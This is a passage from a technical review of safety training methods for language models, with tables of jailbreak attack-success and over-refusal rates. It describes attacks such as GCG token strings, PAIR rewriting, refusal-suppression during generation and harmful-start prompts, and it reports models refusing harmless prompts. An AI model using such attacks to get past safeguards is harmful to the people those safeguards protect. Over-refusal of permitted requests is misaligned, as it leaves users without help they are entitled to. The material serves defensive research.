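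Even a simple disguise can fall outside the data. In 2024 Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion reported that refusal training in several leading models failed to carry over to a small change in a request's grammar. Egida includes that rewording among its training attacks. Adding newly published attacks is how a fixed dataset is supposed to improve, but it also means that Egida's held-out results can't show whether newer models refuse the reworded requests without training on them.

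### Rejected answers from attacked models

A safety-trained model rarely writes the harmful answers that a developer needs as rejected examples. *From Threat to Tool* (Chae, Jin and Kim, 2025) obtains them by attacking the model. The attack monitors the probability of typical refusal words while the model writes, and interferes with the answer when a refusal becomes likely. For each harmful request, the model's normal refusal becomes the chosen answer and its answer under attack the rejected one. A safety classifier removes pairs in which either answer doesn't fit its label.

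This method is the most direct attempt to put the outputs that jailbreaks reach into the training data. It provides the clear contrast between refusing and complying that was missing when Razin and colleagues' models lost their refusals. The prompt in each pair is still the plain request, so the method improves coverage of answers but not of prompts.

Chae and colleagues trained on these pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. If $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, the loss for one pair is

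$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen answer should win. SimPO compares average log probabilities per token, while DPO compares totals. The difference is large for safety data, because refusals are short and harmful answers are long. Suppose the refusal has 20 tokens and the harmful answer has 400. Making the refusal 22,000 times more probable raises its average by 0.5, but making the harmful answer 22,000 times less probable lowers its average by only 0.025. DPO would credit both changes equally. SimPO therefore gives the model much more reason to learn the refusal, which was the part that Zhao and colleagues found DPO neglecting.

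The training set used 2,000 harmful requests from a public Anthropic dataset. The researchers built several versions of it, with rejected answers from different attacks, and tested the trained models on new requests from the same dataset and from three other collections. The table gives the average share of harmful answers over the four tests. (These averages come from the separate test results, because three of the printed averages contain small errors.)

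| Source of the rejected answers | Alpaca | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Jailbreak templates | 31.3% | 18.7% |
| Combining an aligned and an unaligned model | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Altering the model's internal activations | 12.2% | not tested |
| Interfering when a refusal is likely | 7.6% | 16.9% |

Rejected answers from the researchers' own attack worked best on both models, and scores on three general benchmarks barely changed. However, training on answers from the combined models made Mistral less safe. Chae and colleagues describe those answers as often cut off or ungrammatical. This may be because training taught Mistral to avoid broken text more than harmful text, much as a model in the earlier three-answer example learned tone instead of harm.

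The test requests appear to contain no jailbreaks, since Mistral's results before training match, to the second decimal, its results elsewhere in the paper on unmodified requests from the same three collections. The experiment therefore shows that training with harmful answers obtained through an attack can improve refusals of new plain requests. It doesn't establish that this training helps against new jailbreaks. To test that, the researchers would have had to attack the trained models again.

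### Choosing pairs that differ from one another

Egida's results suggested that the number of pairs matters more than their variety, but it counted variety by attack style. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, measure it inside the model instead. They run the model on both answers in a pair, average the hidden embeddings over each answer's tokens, and take the difference:

$$z=h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)$$

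This vector approximates the direction in which the pair will push the model. If two pairs push the model in nearly the same direction, the second adds little.

The method describes each pair by how strongly its vector lies along the main directions in the data, and then selects a subset that is both strong and varied. For two pairs with strengths $q_1$ and $q_2$, the quantity it tries to increase is the logarithm of

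$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-K^2)$$

where $K$ is 1 for identical pairs and approaches 0 as they become less alike. If both strengths are 1, two similar pairs with $K=0.9$ score 0.19 before taking the logarithm, and two dissimilar pairs with $K=0.1$ score 0.99. For larger subsets, a determinant plays the same role. The algorithm adds one pair at a time, choosing whichever most improves a mixture of this score and the new pair's strength. It needs no trial training run and no judge model.

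Zhang and colleagues pooled five public datasets with about 259,000 pairs and selected 30,000 for DPO. The table gives average attack success rates over four jailbreak and harmful-request benchmarks, including WildJailbreak.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 25.4% | 38.5% |
| 30,000 chosen at random | 18.9% | 30.8% |
| 30,000 ranked by strength | 3.9% | 23.1% |
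| 30,000 chosen by DOG-DPO | 3.4% | 22.8% |
| All 259,000 | 2.3% | 25.6% |

Training on a well-chosen eighth of the data worked almost as well as training on the full pool for one model and better for the other. Most of the improvement over random choice came from ranking pairs by signal strength, and the diversity term added less than a point. The diversity term helped more with a budget of 10,000 pairs, where it cut the rate for Llama 3.2 3B from 9.2% to 4.4%. This makes sense because duplicates do more harm in a small dataset.

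On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, even random pairs lowered the success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that evolves its prompts by trial and selection, from 81.7% to 6.5%. DOG-DPO lowered it to 0.2%.

It's less clear what kind of breadth the method selects. The vectors come from differences between answers, so two disguises of one request would look like near-duplicates if the model answered both the same way. In the researchers' own examples, the leading directions correspond to refusing particular kinds of harm, such as fraud or violent crime. The pool also contained 6,410 pairs from Egida, whose creators had kept attack styles apart, but the researchers did not. Their results support choosing pairs carefully, but can't show whether a varied selection transfers better to an unseen attack style.

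On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, over-refusal rose from 12.8% to 15.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 21.8% to 22.3% for Gemma. Random pairs raised it slightly more. SDPO, a rival selection method, led to worse over-refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced attack success to zero on three benchmarks, but the model then refused 39% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Those prompts use the same disguises as the harmful ones, so refusing them can show that a model has learned to reject the disguise itself.

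### Ordinary pairs against two unfamiliar attacks

*Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* concerns a different weakness in fixed data, an imbalance between the two answers in a pair. Its measure is the mutual information between prompt and answer,

$$I(x,y)=H(y)-H(y\mid x)$$

where $H$ is the model's average uncertainty about the next token, without the prompt and then with it. A high value means that the prompt makes the answer much more predictable. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* argues that if one answer in a pair has a much higher value than the other, the model tends to memorize that answer and neglects the preference between them.

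The proposed method, B-DPO, multiplies the two log-probability changes in the DPO loss, $m(y_w)$ and $m(y_l)$, by separate weights:

$$\lambda_w=\frac{2\,I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}+I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}},\qquad \lambda_l=2-\lambda_w$$

When $\alpha=1.5$ and the refusal's mutual information is twice the harmful answer's, the refusal gets a weight of about 0.52 and the harmful answer about 1.48. Another factor keeps the size of each training step close to DPO's.

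The researchers trained three models on 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. Half of the pairs had harmless prompts, and the researchers added no jailbreaks of their own. They then tested the models against two attacks, PAIR and GCG. PAIR is an adaptive attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary language up to 20 times. GCG, which they used as a transfer attack, searches for a string of tokens, usually meaningless to a reader, that makes a model likely to comply. The table gives attack success rates, converted from the shares of safe answers that the researchers report.

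| Model | Attack | Before | DPO | B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | PAIR | 42.0% | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | GCG | 2.6% | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Mistral-7B | PAIR | 68.0% | 28.0% | 20.0% |
| Mistral-7B | GCG | 23.0% | 34.8% | 18.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | PAIR | 56.0% | 44.0% | 42.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 24.7% | 9.5% | 9.1% |

Ordinary DPO made all three models more resistant to PAIR, Mistral by a wide margin, although the training data had not been built around that attack. So preference data collected for general safety can protect against some reworded harmful requests. But the same training made two of the models more vulnerable to GCG, which a developer who tested only against PAIR would have missed.

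B-DPO reversed the damage from GCG. Its advantage over DPO on PAIR is much less certain, because that test has only 50 requests and the differences are two, four and one requests. Balance alone probably doesn't explain the benefit either. Qwen2-7B answered plain harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark safely 84.0% of the time after DPO, 85.3% with the weights alone, 86.6% with the scaling factor alone and 92.0% with both.

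### Did preference training make models resistant to optimized text?

The GCG results seem to conflict with a larger comparison by Meade, Patel and Reddy, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025). They tested 13 open models against GCG and measured how much the optimized text raised the attack success rate over plain requests. Six of the models had received preference training for safety, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Text optimized on other models had almost no effect on these six but often worked on models with only SFT.

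The difference remained when the researchers optimized the text directly against the model being tested. 100 steps of search raised the success rate by at least 40 points on a group of fine-tuned models but left it unchanged on Llama 2 7B Chat and one of the Starling models. On Llama 2 13B Chat, up to 24 hours of search raised it by an average of only four points.

Refusing plain harmful requests was not enough to produce this resistance. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama 2 7B on answers from its chat version. The fine-tuned model refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models, but optimized text still jailbroke it quickly. Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so something in the chat version's later training must have contributed to its resistance.

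These comparisons don't show that offline DPO made models resistant to transferred text. Meade and colleagues group RLHF and DPO together, and note that several of the preference-trained models had also gone through extensive red-teaming, in which people search for attacks so that developers can train against them. The models also differ in their training data. OpenChat-3.5 resisted transferred text too, although it belongs to the fine-tuned group.

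Only one comparison in the study isolates offline preference training. The researchers trained one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT and another with DPO, both on the same Anthropic dataset. The search broke the DPO copy as quickly as the SFT copy and raised its attack success rate by a similar amount. Meade and colleagues suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited for DPO to work well. This is possible, since DPO lowered the success of optimized text on both models that Zhao and colleagues trained. However, Zhao and colleagues used static attacks, whereas Meade and colleagues optimized theirs against the trained copies.

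## Does it help to sample the answers from the model being trained?

A developer who has run out of new attacks can still change the answers in the training data. The prompts stay the same, but the model being trained writes its own answers, and training corrects whatever it writes. This could help because the answers resemble what the model actually says and because they change as the model changes. Storing one batch of the model's answers before training gives only the first benefit, so experiments can separate the two.

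### The first comparisons

The case for sampling began with work on general preferences. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, argued that offline DPO lacks exploration. They proposed running DPO in rounds. Each round adds newly labelled answers from the latest model and trains on all the data collected so far. They note that Anthropic and Meta already collected new human preferences on their latest models about once a week.

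Three studies from 2024 compared online and offline training directly, including the one by Tang and colleagues that credited on-policy sampling. Tajwar and colleagues also found an advantage for on-policy answers, and a separate one for methods that lower the probability of rejected answers, as DPO does. Xu and colleagues included safety in their comparison and found that offline DPO did clearly worse on it than PPO, while DPO repeated on fresh answers roughly matched PPO. Both versions of DPO use the same loss, so the offline version's worse results were probably due to its data. But every new round also adds new labels, and these extra judgments may have mattered as much as which model wrote the answers.

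### The model's own answers against a stronger model's

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts fixed and varied the source of the answers. They gave six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with seven or eight billion parameters, the same supervised training on general and safety examples. They then ran offline DPO on pairs built from 10,000 prompts in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset.

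For one set of pairs, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model marked the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. Other sets kept the model's own answer as the rejected one and took the chosen answer from GPT-4o, a larger open model or the dataset. The reward model also chose from a pool of answers by several models. The reference was the dataset's original pairs, which other models had written and people had labelled.

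Each trained model received 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table averages the attack success rates over the six models and also gives the result under a keyword judge, which looks for refusal phrases.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | GPT-4o judge | Range over models | Keyword judge |
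|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | Model's own | 14.3% | 1–29% | 54.2% |
| Best of eleven models | Worst of eleven models | 22.2% | 4–39% | 36.3% |
| Dataset | Dataset | 25.7% | 4–41% | 73.7% |
| Best of six models | Worst of six models | 28.3% | 3–45% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4o | Model's own | 53.8% | 30–66% | 77.3% |
| Larger open model | Model's own | 54.8% | 33–69% | 85.0% |
| Dataset | Model's own | 56.5% | 31–69% | 85.7% |

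Pairs generated entirely by the model being trained gave the safest result for all six models, as judged by GPT-4o. The cleanest comparison is with pairs from the eleven-model pool, because the same kind of reward model labelled both sets. The model's own pairs led by two to 15 points. With 100 requests per model, the smaller leads could be due to chance, but the model's own pairs did better in all six cases. The source of the answers made almost no difference on general benchmarks.

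The keyword judge gives a different order, with the eleven-model pool first on five models and tied on the sixth. One of the Mistral models, trained on its own pairs, used no refusal phrase in 68% of its answers, yet GPT-4o gave the highest harm score, 5, to only 3%. The model may be refusing in words the keyword judge doesn't look for, or its answers may be too vague to earn a 5. GPT-4o is the better judge, but the size of the advantage depends on which judge is used.

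AdvBench, which Wang and colleagues call a jailbreaking test, consists of plain harmful requests, and they don't describe disguising them. The experiment therefore measures how well each model learned to refuse, and provides little evidence about whether the refusals survive a jailbreak.

### Why the mixed pairs did badly

Two of these experiments used the dataset's chosen answers. Attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time when the rejected answers also came from the dataset, but 56.5% of the time when the model itself generated them, so on-policy answers aren't automatically better.

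Wang and colleagues think the models learned a shortcut. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer and the model being trained wrote every rejected one, training can lower the loss by making the model's writing look more like GPT-4o's, whether or not the model refuses. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps on these pairs, but fell slowly on pairs the model wrote itself.

To see how easy the shortcut was, they trained a simple linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated them almost perfectly on the pairs with GPT-4o, but the scores overlapped on the model's own pairs. Across all the models and datasets, attack success was lowest where the answers were moderately hard for the classifier to separate. Where they were very hard to separate, the pairs probably carried too little information about safety, as happened when Razin and colleagues trained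 on pairs of refusals.

The classifier shows that an easy distinction existed, but not what the models learned from it. Wang and colleagues tried removing three possible differences from the pairs that combined the dataset's chosen answers with the model's own rejected ones, but none of the three explains the failure by itself. The attack success rate was 51% without these changes, 49% after matching the answers' average lengths, 60% after cleaning up stray formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores.

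Bad labels are another possible explanation. In the mixed pairs, nobody checked that the chosen answer was safer than the rejected one. The models had already been through safety training, so some of their "rejected" answers were probably refusals, and DPO would have made those refusals less likely. The same kind of mixture worked for Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, but their rejected answers were all unsafe and their chosen ones safe. Wang and colleagues describe a version of the GPT-4o pairs in which reward-model scores determine which answer is chosen. That version would have tested whether bad labels were the problem, but their full table of safety results doesn't include it.

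The pairs that worked best were offline data. Each model generated its answers before DPO began and was then trained on them for three passes, with none replaced. The result supports offline training on a model's own answers, but it doesn't show whether sampling new answers during training would help further.

### Fresh answers to jailbroken prompts

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, compare stored and fresh answers using prompts that already contain jailbreaks. Their method needs no preference labels. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, sees a plain harmful request $x$, which it usually refuses. The model being trained, the student, sees the same request inside a jailbreak, $\tilde{x}$. The student writes an answer $y$ at every step of training, and each token in it gets the score

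$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Training makes tokens with a high score less likely. Suppose the student answers the encoded stop-sign question and opens with "Sure", to which it gave a probability of 60%. The teacher, looking at the plain question, gives "Sure" 1%, so the score is $\log 60$, or about 4.1. If the student instead opens with a refusal word that has 30% under the student and 90% under the teacher, the score is −1.1 and the word becomes more likely. Averaged over the student's own answers, the scores add up to the KL divergence between the two models.

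The baseline uses the same prompts with stored answers. The teacher answers each plain request once, and SFT trains the student to reproduce that answer when given the jailbroken version. The comparison does not include DPO, an omission Han and colleagues list as a limitation.

Training used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, each placed in a role play or scenario by a jailbreak, usually one generated with PAIR. Before training, the models gave harmful answers to 32% to 38% of 100 other requests with static jailbreaks of the same style. Training on stored answers reduced this to 0.0% for Qwen3-4B, 4.1% for Qwen3-8B and 0.0% for gpt-oss-20b. Training on fresh answers reduced it to 0.0%, 0.0% and 1.1%, respectively. These results alone give a developer no reason to sample fresh answers.

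For the adaptive test, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, separately against each defended model. The attacker had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 held-out requests and received the target's reply after each attempt. It succeeded on almost every request against the undefended models. According to the results section, its average success rate was about 5% when the defense used stored answers and close to zero when it used fresh ones. For Qwen3-4B, the rate was 12% with stored answers and 0% with fresh ones. For Qwen3-8B, it was 4% and 1%, and for gpt-oss-20b there was no real difference.

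The paper reports the baseline inconsistently. Its abstract gives a defense rate of 87%, which would mean 13% of the attacks succeeded. The introduction gives 87% as the attacker's success rate, apparently by mixing up the two rates, and an appendix gives success rates of 16.9%, 12.0% and 0.0% for the three models. The 5% above comes from the results section. Fresh answers do better on average in every version, but their lead could be anywhere from five to 12 points, excluding the introduction's figure.

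It is also hard to credit the whole lead to fresh sampling, because the two methods got very different amounts of training on Qwen3-4B. The fresh version made 18 passes over the prompts with eight answers to each, or about 14,400 answers, while the baseline went over its 100 stored answers five times. For gpt-oss-20b the amounts were much closer, about 1,500 and 900 answers, and so were the attack results. But the baseline ruined gpt-oss-20b. Its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, compared with 88.4% after training on fresh answers. A model that damaged may resist attacks because it can hardly do anything.

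Training on fresh answers also had side effects, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. It lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 80.8% to 59.2%, about as much as the baseline did. Qwen3-4B maintained its math performance, but the share of prompts on which it correctly followed formatting and similar instructions fell from 84.3% to 68.4%.

The near-zero attack rates may also understate how vulnerable the model is. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning improves by building on attempts that partly worked. The judge in this experiment scores every refusal as zero, so an attacker facing a model that refuses nearly everything has almost nothing to learn from. A stronger attacker, or one that started from a different kind of jailbreak, might succeed more often.

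Han and colleagues also trained models to resist sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer. In this experiment, both methods made a single pass over a much larger set of prompts, although the on-policy method sampled four answers to each. On average, the models gave sycophantic answers 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after training on stored answers and 8.1% after training on fresh ones. This result makes it more plausible that some of the on-policy method's advantage on jailbreaks is real.

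### Self-distillation against stored answers from the same model

In the consistency experiment, the stored answers were replies to a different prompt from the one the student saw. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline that fits the preceding question more closely, because its stored answers are safe ones that the model itself wrote to the training prompts. The "safety tax" is the loss of reasoning ability that often comes with safety training.

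The baseline, ThinkSafe, adds a refusal instruction to each harmful prompt, stores the model's answers, discards any that a classifier labels unsafe, and uses SFT to train the model to give the remaining answers without the instruction. In the new method, OPSA, the model answers without the instruction at every training step. A frozen copy of the model that is given the instruction then computes probabilities for each next token, and training moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's. For harmless prompts, the copy gets an instruction to be helpful instead.

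Fu and colleagues also trained on stored answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a much larger model. All three methods used prompts from SafeChain, a safety dataset for reasoning models. The table shows the average share of harmful answers on the HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Larger model's answers, stored | Own answers, stored | Own answers, fresh |
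|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% | 46.7% | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% | 40.5% | 13.8% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% | 51.1% | 42.0% | 32.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% | 34.4% | 10.0% | 8.8% |

On average over the five models, the rate was 41.3% with the larger model's answers, 17.2% with the model's own stored answers, and 12.5% with fresh ones. Most of the improvement was therefore available offline. But part of the drop from 41.3% to 17.2% may have another cause, since ThinkSafe also generated its answers with an explicit instruction to refuse and then filtered them for safety.

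The smaller drop also has more than one possible cause. OPSA changes the loss as well as the sampling, because the frozen copy gives a full set of probabilities at each token, while SFT gives one correct token. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work on ThinkSafe in which feedback at every token worked better than GRPO-style training, which uses sparse rewards. GRPO also samples fresh answers, so sampling fresh answers isn't enough to make a method effective.

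The instruction used to correct the answers also matters. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer from the frozen model into a safe one. They then trained three models with three instructions whose rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, a higher rate before training meant less harm afterward. Sampling from the model being trained finds its unsafe answers, but how much it can learn is limited by how well the frozen model can correct them when given the instruction.

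OPSA also averaged three points higher than ThinkSafe on reasoning and usually refused fewer harmless prompts. The exception was Qwen3-1.7B, which had the largest safety gain of the five models but refused 20.8% of a set of harmless WildJailbreak prompts with OPSA, compared with 7.6% with ThinkSafe.

The results against attacks were much more uneven. The next table compares stored and fresh answers under harmful-start attacks and under PAIR.

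| Model | Harmful start, stored | Harmful start, fresh | PAIR, stored | PAIR, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.7% | 2.3% | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 14.3% | 3.6% | 34.8% | 25.8% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 8.2% | 0.4% | 18.0% | 20.5% |

Fresh answers helped every model against harmful starts. Fu and colleagues found that the instructed copy differed from the untrained model mostly in the first ten tokens of an answer, which means much of the correction falls where such an attack begins. Another, simpler reason may be that these models complied with many harmful requests before training. Their own samples therefore included many answers that had already started to comply, and the instructed copy could correct them from there.

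Training on fresh answers made three of the five models more vulnerable to PAIR, and the average attack success rate rose slightly, from 21.8% to 22.0%. The models also remained vulnerable after this training to jailbreak templates written by people. In four of the five, at least one template in the collection worked for more than 96% of the requests. Qwen3-8B improved most, from 90.6% to 61.6%.

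Han and colleagues got much better results against an attacker that works like PAIR. The models and tests differ, so we can't compare the figures directly. But Han and colleagues trained on jailbreaks from PAIR itself, while Fu and colleagues used prompts that weren't built around it. This suggests that the choice of training prompts may explain more of the resistance than whether the answers were sampled from the model being trained.

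### SafeDPO and online reinforcement learning

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, claim that a developer can do without online sampling altogether. They need stored pairs in which each answer carries a label for safe or unsafe, in addition to the usual preference for the more helpful one. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. When a safe answer then faces an unsafe one, the loss is

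$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_w)-m(y_l)\,]-\Delta\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is a margin by which the safe answer should win. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\Delta=5$, for instance, training has to open a gap of 50 in log probability before the loss falls to the level at which ordinary DPO starts. When both answers are safe, the margin disappears.

They derive this from a strict goal under which the ideal model never gives an unsafe answer. The proof assumes that the reference model has at least some minimum probability of answering safely on every prompt, and it shows that the relabelled pairs have the right objective. But the proof describes the ideal model, and the coverage theorems still limit what a finite set of pairs can achieve.

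The online competitor was SafeRLHF, which trains a reward model and a separate model of harm, then samples answers and improves them with PPO. SafeDPO and SafeRLHF both started from the same fine-tuned Alpaca-7B and used the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K dataset, which has about 27,000 training examples. On the dataset's test prompts, SafeDPO's answers were harmless about 97% of the time according to a trained classifier and 100% according to GPT-4. Five people also rated answers to 100 of the test prompts. Their scores were too close to separate the methods, with SafeDPO at 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, and SafeRLHF at 0.932 and 0.497.

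XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts alongside its 250 harmless ones, showed a larger difference.

| Training | Unsafe prompts answered safely | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| DPO, helpfulness labels, pairs with an unsafe winner removed | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

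SafeDPO answered every unsafe prompt safely but refused about four times as many harmless ones as SafeRLHF. It is hard to say which model is better, since SafeRLHF might also reach 100% safe answers if it were allowed to refuse that many harmless prompts.

The comparison with ordinary DPO is more informative. Labelling the same stored answers for harmlessness instead of helpfulness raised the share of safe replies from 14.5% to 81.5%. SafeRLHF gave safe replies to only six more prompts, with a similar rate of over-refusal. Online sampling added little here once the labels were about safety. Removing the pairs with an unsafe winner was not nearly enough, perhaps because too few of the remaining pairs compared a safe answer directly with an unsafe one.

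All of this evidence concerns plain requests, and most of it comes from prompts in the same dataset as the training data. On such prompts, a well-labelled fixed dataset can match an online method. The main experiments include no jailbreaks, so the claim that safety training needs no online sampling has not been tested on the prompts where sampling was supposed to help.

### When the model already refuses every prompt

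Training on a model's own answers can only correct mistakes that the model still makes. Suppose a model has learned to refuse the plain stop-sign question and complies once in 1,000 answers. GRPO typically samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a group of eight, every answer is a refusal 99.2% of the time. If every refusal earns the same reward, no answer is above average and the model learns nothing about safety from that group.

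The other methods have the same limit. In consistency training and in OPSA, the correction depends on the difference between the student and the frozen copy, so it is almost zero wherever the two agree. When a model writes its own preference pairs and all its answers are refusals, the reward model can only rank one refusal above another. Training on pairs of this kind made Razin and colleagues' models refuse less.

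Some of the public jailbreaks that Han and colleagues collected didn't work on the models even before training. They state that consistency training needs jailbreaks that work, so they had another model write new ones until more than 90% of the training requests had a jailbreak that succeeded. Answers sampled from the model being trained were useful in that experiment partly because the researchers had first searched for prompts that would produce harmful ones.

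A developer can make rare answers more common by sampling more randomly. Han and colleagues did this for the two Qwen models by setting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 1.5. If a refusal's opening word has a probability of 99% and a harmful answer's opening word has a probability of 1%, this setting raises the harmful word's probability to about 4.5%. But more random answers are also more likely to be incoherent, and a higher temperature can't help much if the harmful answer's probability starts at one in a million.

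Xiong and colleagues' online method explores more deliberately. One model gives the best answers it can, and a second is chosen to give answers whose estimated reward is most uncertain. This could eventually produce the short story about the stop sign. But both models answer prompts from the same fixed distribution, so neither would be given the encoded question unless the developer had already included it.

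## What do adversarially generated prompts add?

Someone has to find a prompt such as the encoded stop-sign question before a model can be trained on it. Developers usually search in rounds. They train a model, look for prompts that make it misbehave, add those prompts to the training data with safe answers, and train again. Although each round is offline, because its prompts are collected before training starts, the process as a whole is not, because every search targets the latest model.

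### Attack and repair in rounds

*MART* (2023) automates the rounds. An attacking language model writes new prompts against the current target model, and the target then learns safe answers to them through SFT and rejection sampling (sampling several answers and keeping only the acceptable ones). After several rounds, the rate of unsafe answers fell by 84.7% according to a reward model and by 53.7% according to human raters. About 15% of the original rate therefore remained by the reward model's scores, compared with 46% by the human ratings.

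Microsoft used a similar cycle for its Phi-3 family of small models. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, call it "break-fix". In each round the developers curated data, trained with DPO and ran safety benchmarks, and a red team then looked for remaining weaknesses. Haider and colleagues report that the cycle significantly reduced harmful content in a range of scenarios, but warn that the models still have the basic limitations of any modern language model. Because the data changed in response to the red team's findings, the result supports the cycle as a whole rather than any one part of it.

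In 2026, the standard procedure was still to train an attacker, train the defender on the attacker's prompts, and repeat the two steps, according to Paulus and colleagues at Meta.

A round of red-teaming and retraining can repair only the failures that its search finds. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) found up to 195% more safety failures in non-English conversations than with the usual single English prompts. The study didn't retrain the models it tested, but the figure suggests how much a team would miss if it searched only in English. Automated searches also need a starting set of attack goals. *MTSA* (2025), which repeatedly red-teams multi-turn conversations, took its goals from five existing collections and kept 2,073 of 3,740 after filtering. An attacking model can find new ways to disguise these goals, but the list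 of goals is a fixed dataset.

### One model in two roles

When training proceeds in rounds, the defender always trains on attacks against an older version of itself. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Mickel Liu, Liwei Jiang and colleagues train the attacker and defender together. Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single language model for both roles. The model rewrites a plain request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the defender, without seeing the original. It reasons privately before rewriting or answering, and reinforcement learning updates both roles after each exchange.

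Half of the plain requests are harmful and half are harmless. The attacker has to disguise the harmful ones and make the harmless ones look dangerous. The WildGuard classifier then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains or loses $a$ depending on whether its answer is harmless, and $b$ depending on whether it was right to refuse.

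| Attacker's prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $a+b$ |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | $a-b$ |
| Harmful | Harmful | $-a-b$ |
| Harmless | Harmless and helpful | $a+b$ |
| Harmless | Refusal | $a-b$ |

The attacker receives the opposite amount. It also earns a bonus if the rewritten prompt keeps the original's label, harmful or harmless. Both roles earn another bonus for laying out their reasoning correctly. Suppose the attacker rewrites the stop-sign question as a request from a film's prop department, and the defender lists the tools. The defender loses $a+b$ and the attacker gains it. If the attacker had turned the question into an innocent one about cutting sheet metal, it would not have earned the label bonus. Without the harmless requests, a defender could win every game by refusing.

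### A guarantee for every prompt, at equilibrium

The coverage theorems left out prompts that never occur in training. Liu and colleagues prove a result about every prompt, but for an idealized game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a prompt $x$, the defender chooses an answer $y$, and a judge gives a score $r(x,y)$, which is −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. The attacker tries to lower the average score and the defender tries to raise it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. At such an equilibrium, the defender's answer to any prompt is safe.

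The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt $x_0$. An attacker that always sent $x_0$ would lower the average score to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the average is already −1. But a defender that refused everything would score at least 0, because a refusal is safe. The defender could therefore improve by switching to refusal, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

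This argument holds only if the attacker can send any prompt and the judge is never wrong. If the judge mistakes the short story with the named tool for a safe answer, the defender may write it at equilibrium. The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, whereas a language model samples its answers. With sampling, the same argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. For example, if the best possible answer to one prompt scores 0 and the attacker always sends that prompt, the defender can respond to a second prompt with an excellent answer scoring 1 half the time and a harmful one the other half. Neither side gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium, even though half of the answers to the second prompt are unsafe.

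Liu and colleagues say that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training reaches one. Their training also rewards the attacker for correct formatting and faithful rewriting, which they treat as limits on the attackers that the theorem covers. The theorem leaves out the KL penalty that keeps both roles near the original model during training.

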